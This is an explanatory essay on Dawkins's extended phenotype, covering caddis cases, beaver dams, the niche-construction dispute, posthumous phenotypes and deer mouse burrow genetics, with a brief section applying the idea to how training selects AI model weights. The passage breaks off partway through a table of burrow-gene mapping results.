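# The extended phenotype and where a selected system's boundaries lie

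## What an extended phenotype is and how to tell one

In evolutionary biology, a gene's extended phenotype consists of its effects outside the body that carries it, where those effects influence how well the gene spreads. The British biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the concept in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). A beaver's dam is the standard example. Another is the behaviour of a parasite's host when that behaviour helps the parasite reproduce.

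Living things constantly change their surroundings, but natural selection has shaped only some of these changes. A beaver's dam may hold water because dams that held water helped their builders' genes to spread, whereas the mud a beaver stirs up while building is only a by-product of its movement. Telling the two kinds of effect apart takes some genetics and an argument about what a gene is "for".

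### What a gene is "for"

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that cells copy when they divide and that parents pass on to their offspring. Most of the genes that matter here contain the information for making a protein. A population often contains several versions of the same gene, called alleles. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as size, colour and behaviour, which vary between organisms because their genes and surroundings differ.

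When biologists speak of "a gene for long legs", they mean that a difference in the gene contributes to a difference in leg length. The gene doesn't produce the legs by itself, since many chemical steps lie between a protein and a trait like leg length, and food, temperature and other genes affect most of them. Maynard Smith, in *Genes and Memes*, his 1982 review of Dawkins's book, cites the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who opened his lectures by defining genetics as the study of what causes innate differences between fairly similar organisms. If one person has dark hair and another blond, we can ask whether their genes account for the difference, and the answer is no if one of them uses dye. But asking whether hair colour itself is genetic makes no sense, because hair of any colour requires both genes and an environment.

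Shalizi, in *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, another review of the book, puts the same idea statistically. A gene is for a trait if its different alleles lead to different distributions of the trait, given a particular background of other genes and surroundings. The background has to be specified because an allele that adds a centimetre to leg length in a well-fed herd may add nothing in a starving one.

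This is enough for Dawkins, because evolution works on differences that pass to the next generation. If one deer outgrows another because it ate better as a fawn, the difference may decide which of them survives, but on Maynard Smith's account it does not affect the nature of their young. Some biologists now think this view of inheritance is too narrow. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque, 2022) cites an experiment in which male mice learned to fear an odour that came with mild electric shocks. Their offspring and grand-offspring, which never received the shocks, also startled more at the odour, even when the experimenters used in-vitro fertilisation and foster mothers to rule out learning from the father. A chemical mark on the sperm's DNA probably carried the effect, without any change to the DNA sequence. It is therefore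 safer to speak of inherited differences, of which alleles are the best understood kind.

Dawkins uses the more general term "replicator" for anything that leaves copies and whose differences pass into the copies. A gene is the main example. A vehicle is the unit, usually an organism, that carries replicators and acts on the world. Nothing copies a vehicle directly, so a dog that loses its tail does not have tailless puppies. As Maynard Smith reports Dawkins's view, a structure plainly adapted for a function, such as the eye for seeing, evolved for the benefit of the replicators responsible for its development.

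Two distinctions narrow the class further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dawkins separates germ-line replicators, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, which can be ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies, from dead-end ones, such as the DNA in its wing. He also separates active replicators, which influence their own chances of propagation, from passive ones, which have no effect on the phenotype. Adaptations come from active germ-line replicators.

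Biologists who reason this way often write as though genes had aims, most famously in the phrase "selfish gene." Maynard Smith admits that he sometimes imagines himself as a gene and asks what he would make his carrier do. This language is shorthand, and Shalizi says that all such phrases can be replaced, if tediously, with statements about how differences between alleles affect their representation in later generations.

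### Past the skin

Caddis flies are moth-like insects whose larvae live under water. A larva of the kind Dawkins discusses collects small stones from the stream bed, sticks them together with silk and lives in the tube this makes. The tube protects the larva much as a shell protects a snail, except that a snail secretes its shell instead of building it from material it finds.

Suppose that the larvae of one species differ in the colour of the stones they choose for their cases, and that breeding experiments trace the difference to two alleles of one gene. A geneticist can then speak of a gene for case colour, even though the stones are dead and no cell of the larva made them. Calling it a gene for behaviour instead would not make its effect direct. The gene affects a protein, the protein affects how certain nerve cells grow, the nerve cells affect which stones the larva picks up, and the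 stones give the case its colour. A gene for eye colour also acts through a chain of steps, though that chain stays inside the body. Protein synthesis is the only thing that genes control at all directly, so anyone who stops at the skin, a stopping point Dawkins calls arbitrary, has already accepted a long series of indirect steps and is refusing one more.

If fish are slower to find a dark case on a dark stream bed, larvae with the dark-stone allele survive more often, and selection makes the allele more common. A biologist would explain a dark shell in the same way.

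The caddis argument requires accepting less of Dawkins's wider outlook than his critics tend to suppose. Shalizi counts four premises under the gene-centred view of evolution: genes influence traits statistically, some of those traits influence reproductive success, genes pass mostly intact through reproduction, and nothing larger than a gene meets these conditions. He regards only the last as controversial, since it rules out organisms, groups and species as units that selection could work on in the same way. The caddis argument does not depend on that premise, so a reader who believes in selection between groups can still agree that the case is part of the larva's phenotype.

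The boundary of the body still matters in one way. The genes in a single body mostly leave it in the same eggs or sperm, so what helps one of them to reproduce usually helps them all. This need not be true of genes in different bodies that share a nest. Dawkins devotes his last chapter to why genes are bundled into organisms at all, and Maynard Smith thought this the most original part of the book. The answer depends on whether a new individual starts from a single cell. Each aphid in a clone does, even though all the aphids are genetically identical, but a new nettle shoot growing from an underground root does not. Dawkins argues that selection can favour genes with interesting effects on development only where development begins afresh from one cell. According to Maynard Smith, Dawkins did not claim that this was the final answer.

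### Three kinds of case

Dawkins sorts extended phenotypes by how far the effect lies from the gene. In his undated essay *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, he imagines a research institute, opening in 2032, with a wing for each kind.

The first wing is a museum of built structures. All the nests stand together, whether birds, insects or spiders made them, and each object sits beside the bodily organ that does a similar job. A bowerbird's bower, for example, is next to a lyrebird's tail because both attract mates. When several animals contribute to one structure, the genes that affect it are in different bodies. The institute's geneticists treat these genes as they would treat several genes that jointly affect one trait in one body.

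In the second kind of extended phenotype, a gene's effects appear in another organism. A parasite's genes can change its host's body or behaviour, as when freshwater shrimps infected with a larval worm swim up to the surface, where ducks, the worm's next host, eat them.

The last kind of extended phenotype involves action at a distance, and the usual example is the cuckoo chick. A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler, and the warbler feeds the chick that hatches. The chick influences the warbler through sight and sound, with its open beak and begging calls, because it is outside the warbler's body and has no access to its chemistry. Suppose some cuckoos carry an allele that makes begging more effective. Warblers then bring food more often to chicks with that allele than to chicks with its rival, so by the reasoning used in the caddis case, the warbler's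 flights are part of the phenotype of a cuckoo gene. They are also part of the phenotype of warbler genes. Dawkins includes all animal communication in this category.

He sums the three up in his "central theorem of the extended phenotype", which says that an animal's behaviour tends to maximise the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whichever body those genes are in. Shalizi warns against taking this at face value, and reads it as advice to look for genes that benefit, possibly in some other body, rather than as a claim that such genes always exist. That seems the right reading, because the idea makes it easy to suspect such genes in a great many cases. Maynard Smith mentions one that Dawkins's colleagues kept suggesting, that cold viruses make people sneeze because sneezing spreads the virus to new hosts. That could be true, but sneezing could also be the body's way of clearing its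 nose, and the virus may just benefit from it.

### Three questions

Later authors have used the term in ways that would settle such cases too quickly. *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine* (Valentino and Greenspan, 2019) defines an extended phenotype as an effect that appears in an organism whose own cells lack the gene, which excludes the caddis case. Edelaar and colleagues use a much broader definition, which includes any change an organism makes to its environment that could affect its own reproductive success. *Extended phenotype of phytoplasmas in eukaryotic systems*, a 2026 review about bacteria that infect plants, adds a fourth form to Dawkins's three. This form dates from 2018 and involves complex ecosystems.

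Dawkins himself holds a stricter line. In an article of 2004 with the pointed title "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended", he reserved the name for effects that are "candidate adaptations for the benefit of alleles responsible for variations in them". He did not turn this into a checklist, but three questions reconstruct the criterion fairly closely:

1. Does the effect vary with inherited differences?
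2. Does the effect change how well the variants spread?
3. Does the benefit go to the variant that caused it?

The first question repeats the "gene for" argument. If every larva in a species picked stones in the same way whatever alleles it carried, selection would have no differences to act on, at least for now. But an effect that is uniform now may still be the result of past selection that removed the alternatives, so the question sometimes has to be about variants that no longer exist.

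The second question excludes by-products, which are effects of a selected trait that do not help it spread. For example, a heavier wading bird leaves deeper footprints. If alleles for greater weight spread because heavy birds survive cold winters, deep footprints spread with them, and footprint depth varies with the alleles just as weight does. But the footprints are a by-product, because filling them in would not change which birds survive.

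A correlation with success is therefore not enough. Edelaar and colleagues give the example of laying dates in birds, which are partly heritable. Birds that lay early in the season typically raise more young. The breeder's equation gives the expected change per generation as R = h²S, where h² is the heritability of the trait and S measures how far the animals that reproduce differ in it from the population as a whole. Both factors are above zero, so laying dates should become earlier over the generations, but often they do not. Birds that are in good condition because of a favourable environment both lay early and raise more young, and the early date itself contributes nothing. An effect outside the body can likewise correlate with success without contributing to it.

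The third question is where most of the trouble lies, and a little arithmetic helps. Laland and Sterelny (2006), who think that the standard theory leaves something out, describe how it treats a beaver's dam: it considers only the payoffs to the underlying genes, and concludes that selection favoured dam-building alleles over their rivals. Take a population in which half the animals carry an allele for better dams. To keep things simple, let every offspring inherit the type of its one parent. If p is the carriers' share, and carriers leave a offspring each while the others leave b, the share in the next generation is

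p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With invented values of a = 1.1 and b = 1.0, the share rises from 50% to 0.55/1.05, or 52.4%, in one generation and to about 72% after ten. If the pond behind the better dams instead helps every animal in the area equally, carriers and non-carriers both leave 1.1 offspring. The share then stays at 0.55/1.10, or 50%, in every generation, even though the dams are just as good and the population is better off than in the first case.

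| Who gains from the pond | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Carriers' share, next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers only | 1.10 | 1.00 | 52.4% |
| Carriers most, others somewhat | 1.10 | 1.06 | 50.9% |
| Everyone equally | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50.0% |
| Everyone equally, and building costs the carriers 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 49.5% |

In the last row, selection slowly removes the allele that produces the pond, even though everybody, including the carriers, gains from it. Selection depends on how carriers do relative to non-carriers, regardless of how large the shared benefit is.

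In real populations a benefit rarely spreads evenly, because ponds are local and families tend to live together. Dawkins relies on this when he argues, in a passage Shalizi quotes, that genes for high dams will on average themselves receive the benefits or bear the costs of high dams, even though several beavers may have built each one. Whether this is true on average depends on which beavers live near whose dams.

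Dawkins's own limiting case is the architect. He counts a beaver's dam as an extended phenotype but not an architect's building, because the building's design makes the alleles that the architect carries neither more nor less likely to be selected. Even if inherited differences in, say, spatial imagination affect the drawings, which would satisfy the first question, the case fails on the second because those alleles do not become more common when the building is good. The verdict would change only if better buildings regularly led to more surviving children, and did so because of the alleles behind the design.

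### Why the question arises for trained models

An AI model has no genes, but it too has been shaped by a process that keeps some variations and discards others, and it too affects things outside itself. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In gradient descent, the usual method, a computer measures the model's error on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower that error, makes the changes and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make outputs with a high score, or reward, more likely. After training comes deployment, in which real users work with the model, usually while its weights stay fixed. Developers often also run a slower outer loop, in which they compare whole models or training runs and keep the better ones. A deployed model can change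 what its users click on, believe or write, and some of those changes can in turn affect the error, the reward or the developers' choice. Dawkins's criterion then applies, with weights in place of alleles. An effect on users meets it if the effect differs between one setting of the weights and another, if that difference alters which weights training or the outer loop keeps, and if the advantage goes to the weights that caused the effect rather than equally to every rival model. A change in users that never affects the error, the reward or the developers' choice fails the second condition, however large it is.

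## Beaver dams and the objection from niche construction

Beavers swim fast but are slow on land. When a family dams a stream, the water rises over the entrances to the lodge, the heap of sticks and mud where the family lives, so wolves and bears can no longer walk in. The pond also lets the beavers float branches home instead of dragging them. In places with cold winters, the pond is usually too deep to freeze to the bottom, so the beavers can swim under the ice to a store of branches they sank in the autumn. Beavers on a lake or a large river already have deep water, and many of them dig a burrow in the bank and build no dam.

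A beaver with a dam and a beaver without one may carry the same alleles but live on different rivers, which complicates the genetics of dam building.

### What sets off the building

The Swedish ethologist Lars Wilsson kept European beavers in captivity in the 1960s and published his results in 1971. Young beavers that he had raised apart from adults built dams when they first had running water, although they had never seen a dam. When Wilsson played them recordings of running water through a loudspeaker, they piled building material against it, even though no water was escaping there.

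This response works well in a stream because water is usually loudest where it escapes, so a beaver that covers the source of the noise tends to plug the leak. Sound is probably not the only cue, since other observers have reported that beavers eventually block a pipe that drains their pond silently.

The experiments show that a beaver does not need to learn dam-building from other beavers. Before speaking of a gene for higher dams, a geneticist would need evidence that beavers build differently because they carry different alleles, and the experiments do not provide it.

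Nobody appears to have mapped an allele that makes one beaver's dam higher, tighter or better placed than another's. Mapping one would be difficult because beavers take two or three years to mature and have only one litter a year. They also build as families, so a researcher would struggle to attribute a dam to one animal. Researchers often trace genes that affect building by crossing two species that build differently, but the two living species of beaver have different numbers of chromosomes (40 in the North American, 48 in the European), and attempts to cross them have not produced living young.

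In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins acknowledged that no one had done a genetic study of beaver dams, but argued that his case did not need one. If dams evolved by natural selection, then beavers with different alleles must at some time have built different dams. The inference is sound, but it depends on the premise that dams evolved by natural selection, and the evidence for that is indirect. Dams take a great deal of work, beavers tend to build them where the water is too shallow rather than where it is deep, and the behaviour develops without teaching. This makes a good case that dam-building is an adaptation, but it does not show how many genes were involved, what else they did, or how much a better dam helped any of them spread.

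### The lake as phenotype

Dawkins regarded a beaver's dam as an extended phenotype and the lake it creates as a huge one. His reason was that a beaver family soon uses up the trees close to a stream, and the longer shoreline of a lake brings more trees within reach without long and dangerous walks. He compared the lake to a spider's web, since both increase the area in which their maker can feed.

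If the caddis larva's case belongs to its phenotype, then a beaver's phenotype seems to include the lake as well as the dam. A dam that held back no water would be useless to a beaver, so any benefit that made dam-building alleles spread must have come through the water.

The dam's effects do not stop at the shoreline either. The lake drowns trees, traps silt, raises the water table and attracts frogs and mosquitoes, and any allele that raised the dam would change all of these effects. By the previous section's criterion, only the effects that help such an allele to spread belong to its phenotype. Deep water at the lodge entrance qualifies, and so does the long shoreline if Dawkins was right about the food, but the mosquitoes do not, regardless of their number. Some properties of the lake therefore belong to the phenotype and others are by-products, so the boundary between them cannot be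 drawn on a map.

### What the objection says is missing

Niche construction is the activity by which organisms change the selection that acts on themselves or others. According to *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016), the biologist Richard Lewontin brought the idea to prominence in the 1980s, and John Odling-Smee coined the name in 1988. Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman then developed it into a theory. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose review of their 2003 book was partly critical, later joined Laland in defending the theory.

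Advocates of niche construction accept that selection favoured dam-building alleles, but they object that Dawkins traces the dam's effects back to those alleles and stops there. Once dams are common, most beavers are born beside a pond, and selection on their other traits takes place there too. A broad tail may be more useful to a beaver that spends its life in deep, still water. Teeth wear differently in an animal that fells trees for building as well as for food. A family that shares one lodge through the winter has more need to get along, and its members catch each other's diseases more easily. The genes behind these traits may have nothing to do with building. Laland and colleagues include social behaviour and vulnerability to disease among the beaver traits on which a dam alters selection. A dam also alters selection on other species, since it changes which plants and animals can live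 along the stream.

Laland and Sterelny point out that beaver families often maintain a dam for decades, which can be much longer than any one beaver lives. A young beaver therefore receives both its parents' genes and an environment that earlier beavers altered. Odling-Smee called this altered environment an ecological inheritance. A beaver can also inherit one from unrelated beavers by moving into an abandoned pond.

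This kind of inheritance can change the course of evolution in ways that a model with a fixed environment would miss. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman showed it in the 1990s with models of two genes, one that affects how much of some resource the organisms create and another whose alleles do better or worse depending on how much of the resource there is. A simplified version with invented numbers gives the idea. Let R be the share of a valley's streams that beavers have turned into ponds, and let p be the share of beavers that build. Suppose that 80% of the ponds survive from one generation to the next and that new building adds the rest:

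R′ = 0.8R + 0.2p.

Suppose also that an allele for some pond-dwelling trait spreads when R is above 50% and declines when it is below. If every beaver in a valley without ponds begins to build, R rises to 20%, 36%, 49% and then 59%, so the pond allele starts to spread only in the fourth generation. If all building stops after R has reached 100%, R falls to 80%, 64%, 51% and then 41%, so the pond allele keeps spreading for three more generations. Laland and Sterelny call these effects time lags and evolutionary momentum. Someone who measured only the beavers' present behaviour would get the direction of selection wrong in both periods.

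### Doesn't earlier selection explain it anyway?

The natural answer is that the alleles for building dams came first. Selection favoured these alleles, they produced dams, and the dams changed selection on beavers' tails, so everything traces back to selection on genes. Laland and Sterelny make two replies, one of which applies to beavers better than the other.

Advocates of niche construction argue that genetic differences do not explain some of it. Their main example is dairy farming. Most adult humans cannot digest much lactose, the sugar in milk, but the alleles that let adults digest it are common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. No allele for dairy farming explains why one society keeps cattle for milk and another does not, yet farming created the selection that made the digestion alleles spread. In a model that Laland and Sterelny describe, these alleles became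 common within the available 300 generations, or about 6,000 years, only if the children of milk drinkers very reliably became milk drinkers themselves. *Why is niche construction contentious?*, an undated page on the advocates' website, adds that an evolved ability to learn does not explain why particular human populations took up dairying.

The dairy case is persuasive, but it does not apply to the dam, because Wilsson's young beavers built without anyone to copy. Experience may affect where a beaver builds and how well, but dam-building still looks much more like a product of past selection than dairy farming does.

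The reply that does bear on beavers concerns the order of causes. Even if alleles control the building, they spread in valleys that earlier beavers had already altered, and their success depended partly on the ponds there. Laland and Sterelny describe a process they call reciprocal causation, in which each small change in what the animals build alters selection. This makes further genetic changes more likely, and those changes alter what the animals build. If they are right, "the genes came first" is true of any one step but does not explain the whole sequence.

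Laland and colleagues report a set of tests, simplified from other work, for niche construction and its effect on evolution. Niche construction occurs when an organism significantly modifies its environment and the modification changes selection on some organism. It has affected evolution only if at least one population has then evolved in response. Beavers clearly modify their environment, and it would be surprising if such large changes did not alter selection. But Laland and colleagues admit that for many of the standard examples, including nests and burrows, nobody has yet demonstrated that the construction fed back on the evolution of the builder or of any other species. For the dam's effects on beaver traits, they cite a 1988 article on how beavers alter North American streams, which describes ecology and does not record changes in beaver alleles.

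It is hard to show that dams shaped the beaver's tail and teeth, because both would be useful in any river and the beaver's ancestors may have had something like them before the first dam. Laland and Sterelny suggest comparing related species to find out whether a trait evolved after the construction thought to have affected it. Only two species of beaver survive, and both build dams, so this comparison would have to rely on fossils. The claim that dams reshaped the beaver is therefore plausible but still unproven for any particular trait.

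### Dawkins's reply

Dawkins answered the niche-construction school in the 2004 article that contains his strict definition of the extended phenotype. He objected that they used one name for two things. An animal may alter its surroundings as an adaptation, as a beaver does with a dam, or merely as a consequence of living there. He proposed calling the second kind of alteration "niche changing" and keeping "niche construction" for the adaptations, which he regarded as a special case of the extended phenotype. He called it "little short of pernicious" to use "niche construction" for by-products too, because "construction" suggests that the result is good for the builder, and elsewhere in the article he wanted the phrase "abandoned forthwith".

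The worry is fair, because advocates of niche construction define the term so broadly that it covers the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal's body. Someone who learns that beavers and photosynthetic bacteria both engage in niche construction could easily conclude that the bacteria released oxygen to improve the atmosphere.

In *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction* (2005), Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman defend the broad definition by pointing to the effects by-products can have. Certain snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow just under the surface of limestone, and they have to eat the rock to reach them. They excrete the rock as soil, at about a metric ton per hectare per year, which is enough to affect the whole desert ecosystem. The soil is a by-product of the snails' feeding, not its function, but it still alters selection on desert plants and animals.

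They then concede that selection can shape a constructed thing that is an adaptation in a way that it cannot shape a mere effect, which is why a weaverbird's nest has a rich structure and detritus has none. They write that the distinction between adaptation and effect would be of paramount importance if the only feedback from building went to the genes for building. They consider the distinction irrelevant only for the feedback to other genes.

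This largely settles the dispute over the word, because the two sides are asking different questions. Dawkins wants to know which outside effects selection has shaped, and he can't answer that without the distinction. Niche-construction theorists ask what has shaped selection, so they count a ton of snail soil whether or not it benefits the snails, since even a by-product can be a major cause.

The separation is not complete. Laland and colleagues, in 2016, cite models in which a form of building spreads even though it does nothing for its builder. The builders' altered surroundings favour some other allele, and because that allele is found more often in builders and their offspring than chance would predict, the building allele spreads with it. They describe this as selection of the building trait but not selection for it, a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced. That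 label is open to doubt, because in these models the building allele would not have spread without its effect on the surroundings, so the effect indirectly influences the allele's success. Whether the result counts as an adaptation depends on how direct the benefit has to be, and Dawkins cannot easily insist on a direct one, since he accepted many indirect steps between a gene and a lake.

Dawkins also wrote that "cyclical causation" left him cold, because changes in genes sometimes cause changes in bodies, while experimental changes to bodies never cause corresponding changes in genes. Breaking a dam, likewise, does nothing to the DNA of the beavers behind it. Laland and Sterelny accept this for bodies but deny it for environments when populations are considered over many generations. If someone broke every dam in one valley for a thousand years and left the dams in the next valley alone,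 the difference in dams might well cause the two beaver populations to differ in their allele frequencies. This would be the kind of experimental intervention Dawkins asked for. Causation can therefore run only from genes to dams within a beaver's lifetime and still run in both directions over many generations.

### The sceptics and the advocate in one paper

Ten years after that exchange, Laland and four biologists who disagreed with him wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014). The sceptics first wrote it as a critique and sent it to Laland for comment. It became a joint article that sets out each side's answers.

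Despite the earlier polemics, they agreed that biologists can study niche construction with standard evolutionary theory and had done so long before the term existed. Laland also accepted that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not make in principle, though he added that the same is true of many useful theories.

The remaining dispute was partly over the phrase "evolutionary process". The sceptics reserve it for the four processes they count as directly changing gene frequencies: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift (change by chance). On this view a new pond is like a change in the climate. It can alter which alleles do well, but selection is what changes their frequencies. Laland uses the phrase for anything that systematically biases the direction or speed of evolution. He rejects the comparison with climate because the amount of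 pond in a valley, unlike the weather, depends on the beavers' own activity, often over several generations.

Laland has the stronger argument on this point, whatever one calls it. In the pond model above, R depends on p, and replacing R with an outside variable would remove the lag and the momentum unless that variable happened to have the same history. But the model uses only ordinary population genetics, so the sceptics can accept all of it and reply that it doesn't require a new theory of evolution.

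The deeper disagreement is over adaptation. The sceptics hold that only natural selection can explain the appearance of design, because only selection sorts effects by whether they help. Organisms can make their surroundings better or worse for themselves, and the sceptics see no process within niche construction that would keep the improvements and discard the damage. Laland answers that organisms which usually harmed themselves would not survive for long, so construction must on average help the constructor in the short term. That is true, but his explanation relies on selection or learning to remove the harmful activities, so he seems to concede that something other than niche construction does the sorting.

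The sceptics accepted that the niche-construction perspective may have drawn attention to neglected topics, of which the beaver's dam "may be a good example", but denied that standard theory would never have reached them. The charge that Dawkins left out half of the causal story therefore still holds as a criticism of what biologists had chosen to study, but Laland's own concession rules out the claim that gene-centred theory could not deal with the missing half.

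### Dams that outlive their builders

The early models did not address how lasting effects could help the builders' own alleles spread. Laland and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that their models had no spatial structure, so any increase in the resource benefited the whole population. As the previous section showed, a benefit shared by the whole population gives no advantage to the allele that causes it. The problem is especially clear when a dam outlasts its builder, since a dead beaver can't have any more young however good the pond is.

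Laurent Lehmann, an evolutionary biologist, worked out when an allele's effects after its bearer's death can influence whether the allele spreads, in a 2008 paper whose subtitle refers to "posthumous extended phenotypes". He used inclusive fitness, a method W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. It adds up an allele's effects on its bearer's own reproduction and on the reproduction of others, weighting each effect on others by relatedness, which is roughly how much more likely than average the other individual is to carry the same allele by descent. Lehmann extended the sum to individuals who live after the bearer's death. Even an effect in the distant future can then influence whether the allele spreads, provided the individuals it reaches are disproportionately likely to have inherited the allele from the one who caused it.

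Lehmann's equations cover populations divided into many local groups. The logic is visible in a much simpler case, which is not his. Let one breeder occupy each site and, for the moment, let offspring inherit everything from a single parent. An allele makes its bearer build a sturdier dam at a cost of c offspring. The dam does nothing extra for the builder but gives b additional offspring to whoever breeds at the site in each later generation, for as long as it stands. It survives each generation with probability d, and with probability s the next breeder is a child of the last one and not an incomer. Incomers carry the allele no more often than average, so their gains do not help it. The allele spreads if

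−c + b(sd + (sd)² + (sd)³ + …) = −c + b·sd / (1 − sd) > 0.

With c = 0.10, b = 0.10 and d = 0.8, the outcome depends on who takes over the site:

| Chance that the breeder's child takes over | Later gain that counts for the allele | Net effect on the allele |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.257 | +0.157 |
| 50% | 0.067 | −0.033 |
| 10% | 0.009 | −0.091 |

The dam is equally good in every row, and over its life it yields an expected 0.4 extra offspring in total across the beavers that benefit from it. Only the share of those offspring that goes to the builder's line changes. The allele breaks even when the builder's child has a 62.5% chance of taking over the dam.

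Sexual reproduction makes the condition harder to meet. A child inherits a given copy of an allele with probability one half, so unless incoming mates tend to carry the allele too, the weight of future gains halves with each generation. With this halving included, even the 90% row is negative (−0.044).

So it matters whether descendants stay nearby, but relatives who live close together compete for the same sites and food. An animal that helps its neighbours to breed may only be crowding out its own young, and in standard models this competition can cancel the whole benefit of helping local kin. Lehmann had shown in an earlier paper, from 2007, that a delay can avoid this problem, because an animal does not compete directly with the relatives it helps in the future. Scott-Phillips and colleagues mention both of Lehmann's papers among the models in which benefits to distant descendants can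 favour traits that would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

The same reasoning applies to damage. The worked example in Lehmann's 2008 paper is resource consumption, where an animal that takes more now leaves less for later generations at the same place. A beaver family that fells every tree around its pond gains food immediately but degrades the site. Selection can favour restraint if the family's descendants will live there, but hardly at all if unrelated beavers will.

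Dam-building is worthwhile for real beavers even without posthumous gains, since a builder normally uses its own pond. Those gains would matter more for details, such as whether it is worth the extra work to build a dam that lasts twenty years instead of ten. Young beavers usually leave their parents at about two and look for a site elsewhere, which reduces the gains, while continuous occupation by one family would increase them. Dams that families maintain for decades are therefore weak evidence that selection has favoured durability. One would also need to know how often the later occupants descend from the builders.

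Lehmann's result partly supports both sides. The niche-construction school was right that an old dam can influence evolution after its builders have died, and that a model must track the dam to capture this influence. But the analysis counts benefits to alleles and their copies throughout, and the dam's effect is an extended phenotype only where the benefit returns to the allele responsible. A pond that passes to unrelated animals is still an ecological inheritance, though it isn't an adaptation of the beaver that made it.

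### The dispute since then

The argument continued after the joint paper. In 2017 the blog Why Evolution Is True recommended a new critique by Manan Gupta and colleagues in a post titled *Niche construction: does it represent a vastly neglected phenomenon in evolutionary thought?* Niche construction is part of a wider programme to revise evolutionary theory, the extended evolutionary synthesis, which the post calls "largely misguided". The post also criticises an $11 million John Templeton Foundation grant to about 50 investigators led by Laland. Laland, who now publishes as Kevin Lala, restated the case for the wider programme with Feldman and three other biologists in *Evolution Evolving* (2024).

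In 2025 and 2026, biologists were still using both vocabularies and had not agreed on whether niche construction is an evolutionary process. Some uses of Dawkins's term "extended phenotype", such as the ecosystem form in the 2026 review of plant-infecting bacteria, have moved closer to his opponents' subject. More beaver data could settle whether dams have changed beavers, though probably not what the word "process" should mean. Researchers could, for instance, compare the alleles that affect disease resistance or social behaviour between populations that have long lived behind dams and populations that have long lived in river banks.

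## Deer mouse burrows: genes traced to a structure outside the body

Two closely related North American mice dig very different burrows but will breed with each other, whereas attempts to cross the two living species of beaver have failed. The oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*) lives in open country in the southeastern United States. Its long entrance tunnel leads to a nest chamber, and a second tunnel climbs from the nest and stops just below the surface. Biologists call this the escape tunnel because the mouse can break through the remaining soil and get away if a snake comes in at the entrance. The deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*), which lives in forests and prairies across much of the continent, digs one short tunnel to a nest.

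Most related species dig short burrows or none. The Aztec mouse digs a long one, according to the review *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, but it too lacks an escape tunnel. The oldfield mouse's burrow, which has one, therefore probably evolved more recently.

### Measuring what a mouse has dug

Geneticists know less about behaviour than about bones or fur, partly because behaviour is hard to quantify. Burrowing is easier to measure than most behaviours because it leaves a physical trace that researchers can preserve (Hu and Hoekstra, 2017, *Peromyscus burrowing*).

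Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, measured 30 burrows of wild oldfield mice at eight sites. They pushed plastic tubing into the entrance and slowly dug towards the nest until the mouse left, then filled the burrow with polyurethane foam and dug out the hardened cast. The burrows averaged 181 cm in total length. In silty soil, which packs harder, they were shallower but not shorter. Weber and colleagues therefore based the genetic work on length, which depends less on where a mouse lives.

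In the laboratory, each mouse had three trials of about 46 hours alone in an enclosure with 700 kg of hard-packed sand, and the researchers made a cast of whatever it dug. Laboratory burrows were much shorter than wild ones, but the species still differed. Oldfield mice dug longer entrance tunnels, and only they dug escape tunnels.

### What the hybrids built

Weber and colleagues mated one female deer mouse with one male oldfield mouse and obtained 13 hybrids, each with one set of chromosomes from each species. All 13 dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as an oldfield mouse's. The oldfield alleles are therefore largely dominant, meaning one copy is enough to produce the effect.

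The hybrids all carry the same mixture of chromosomes, so comparing them can't show which chromosomes matter. The researchers therefore mated them with deer mice, a step called a backcross, and tested 272 of the offspring. A hybrid shuffles its two sets of chromosomes when it makes eggs or sperm, so it passes on the oldfield version of any given region half the time. The deer mouse parent passes on only deer mouse versions, so a backcross mouse has either one oldfield copy or none at each point in the genome.

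Entrance tunnels in this generation varied in length, and 36 of the 272 mice, or about one in eight, dug tunnels as long as an oldfield mouse's. If a long tunnel required oldfield alleles in three separate regions, the expected share would be ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Escape tunnels appeared in 46% of the mice, close to the half expected from a single region. The two features were weakly correlated. Some mice dug a long entrance tunnel without an escape tunnel, and others dug a short entrance tunnel with one, which would be unlikely if one set of alleles controlled the whole design.

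These ratios are suggestive, but other genetic arrangements could also produce them. For example, a mouse might dig an escape tunnel whenever it inherits enough gene variants that each have a small effect.

### From burrow to chromosome

To locate the regions, Weber and colleagues used 526 markers, places in the DNA where the two species reliably differ by one letter. At each marker, they could compare the burrows of backcross mice that had an oldfield copy with the burrows of those that didn't. A difference suggests that the marker lies near a gene that affects burrowing, because offspring usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together.

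The strength of the evidence is the lod score:

lod = log₁₀ (probability of the burrow data if the region has an effect / probability if it has none).

A score of 3 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable with an effect than without one. With hundreds of markers, however, some will score well by luck. To measure how high scores get by chance, the researchers shuffled the burrow measurements among the mice 2,000 times, which breaks any real link with the DNA, and recalculated the scores. This gave a threshold of about 3.05 for a 5% risk of a false result anywhere in the genome.

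They found three regions associated with entrance-tunnel length and one with the escape tunnel, all on different chromosomes. (A linkage group is a set of markers that tend to pass on together, and here each corresponds to one chromosome.)

| Linkage group | Feature | Lod score | Variation explained | Effect of one oldfield copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrance-tunnel length | 2.48 | 3.6% | About 3 cm longer |
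| 2 | Entrance-tunnel length | 3.34 | 4.9% | About 3 cm longer |
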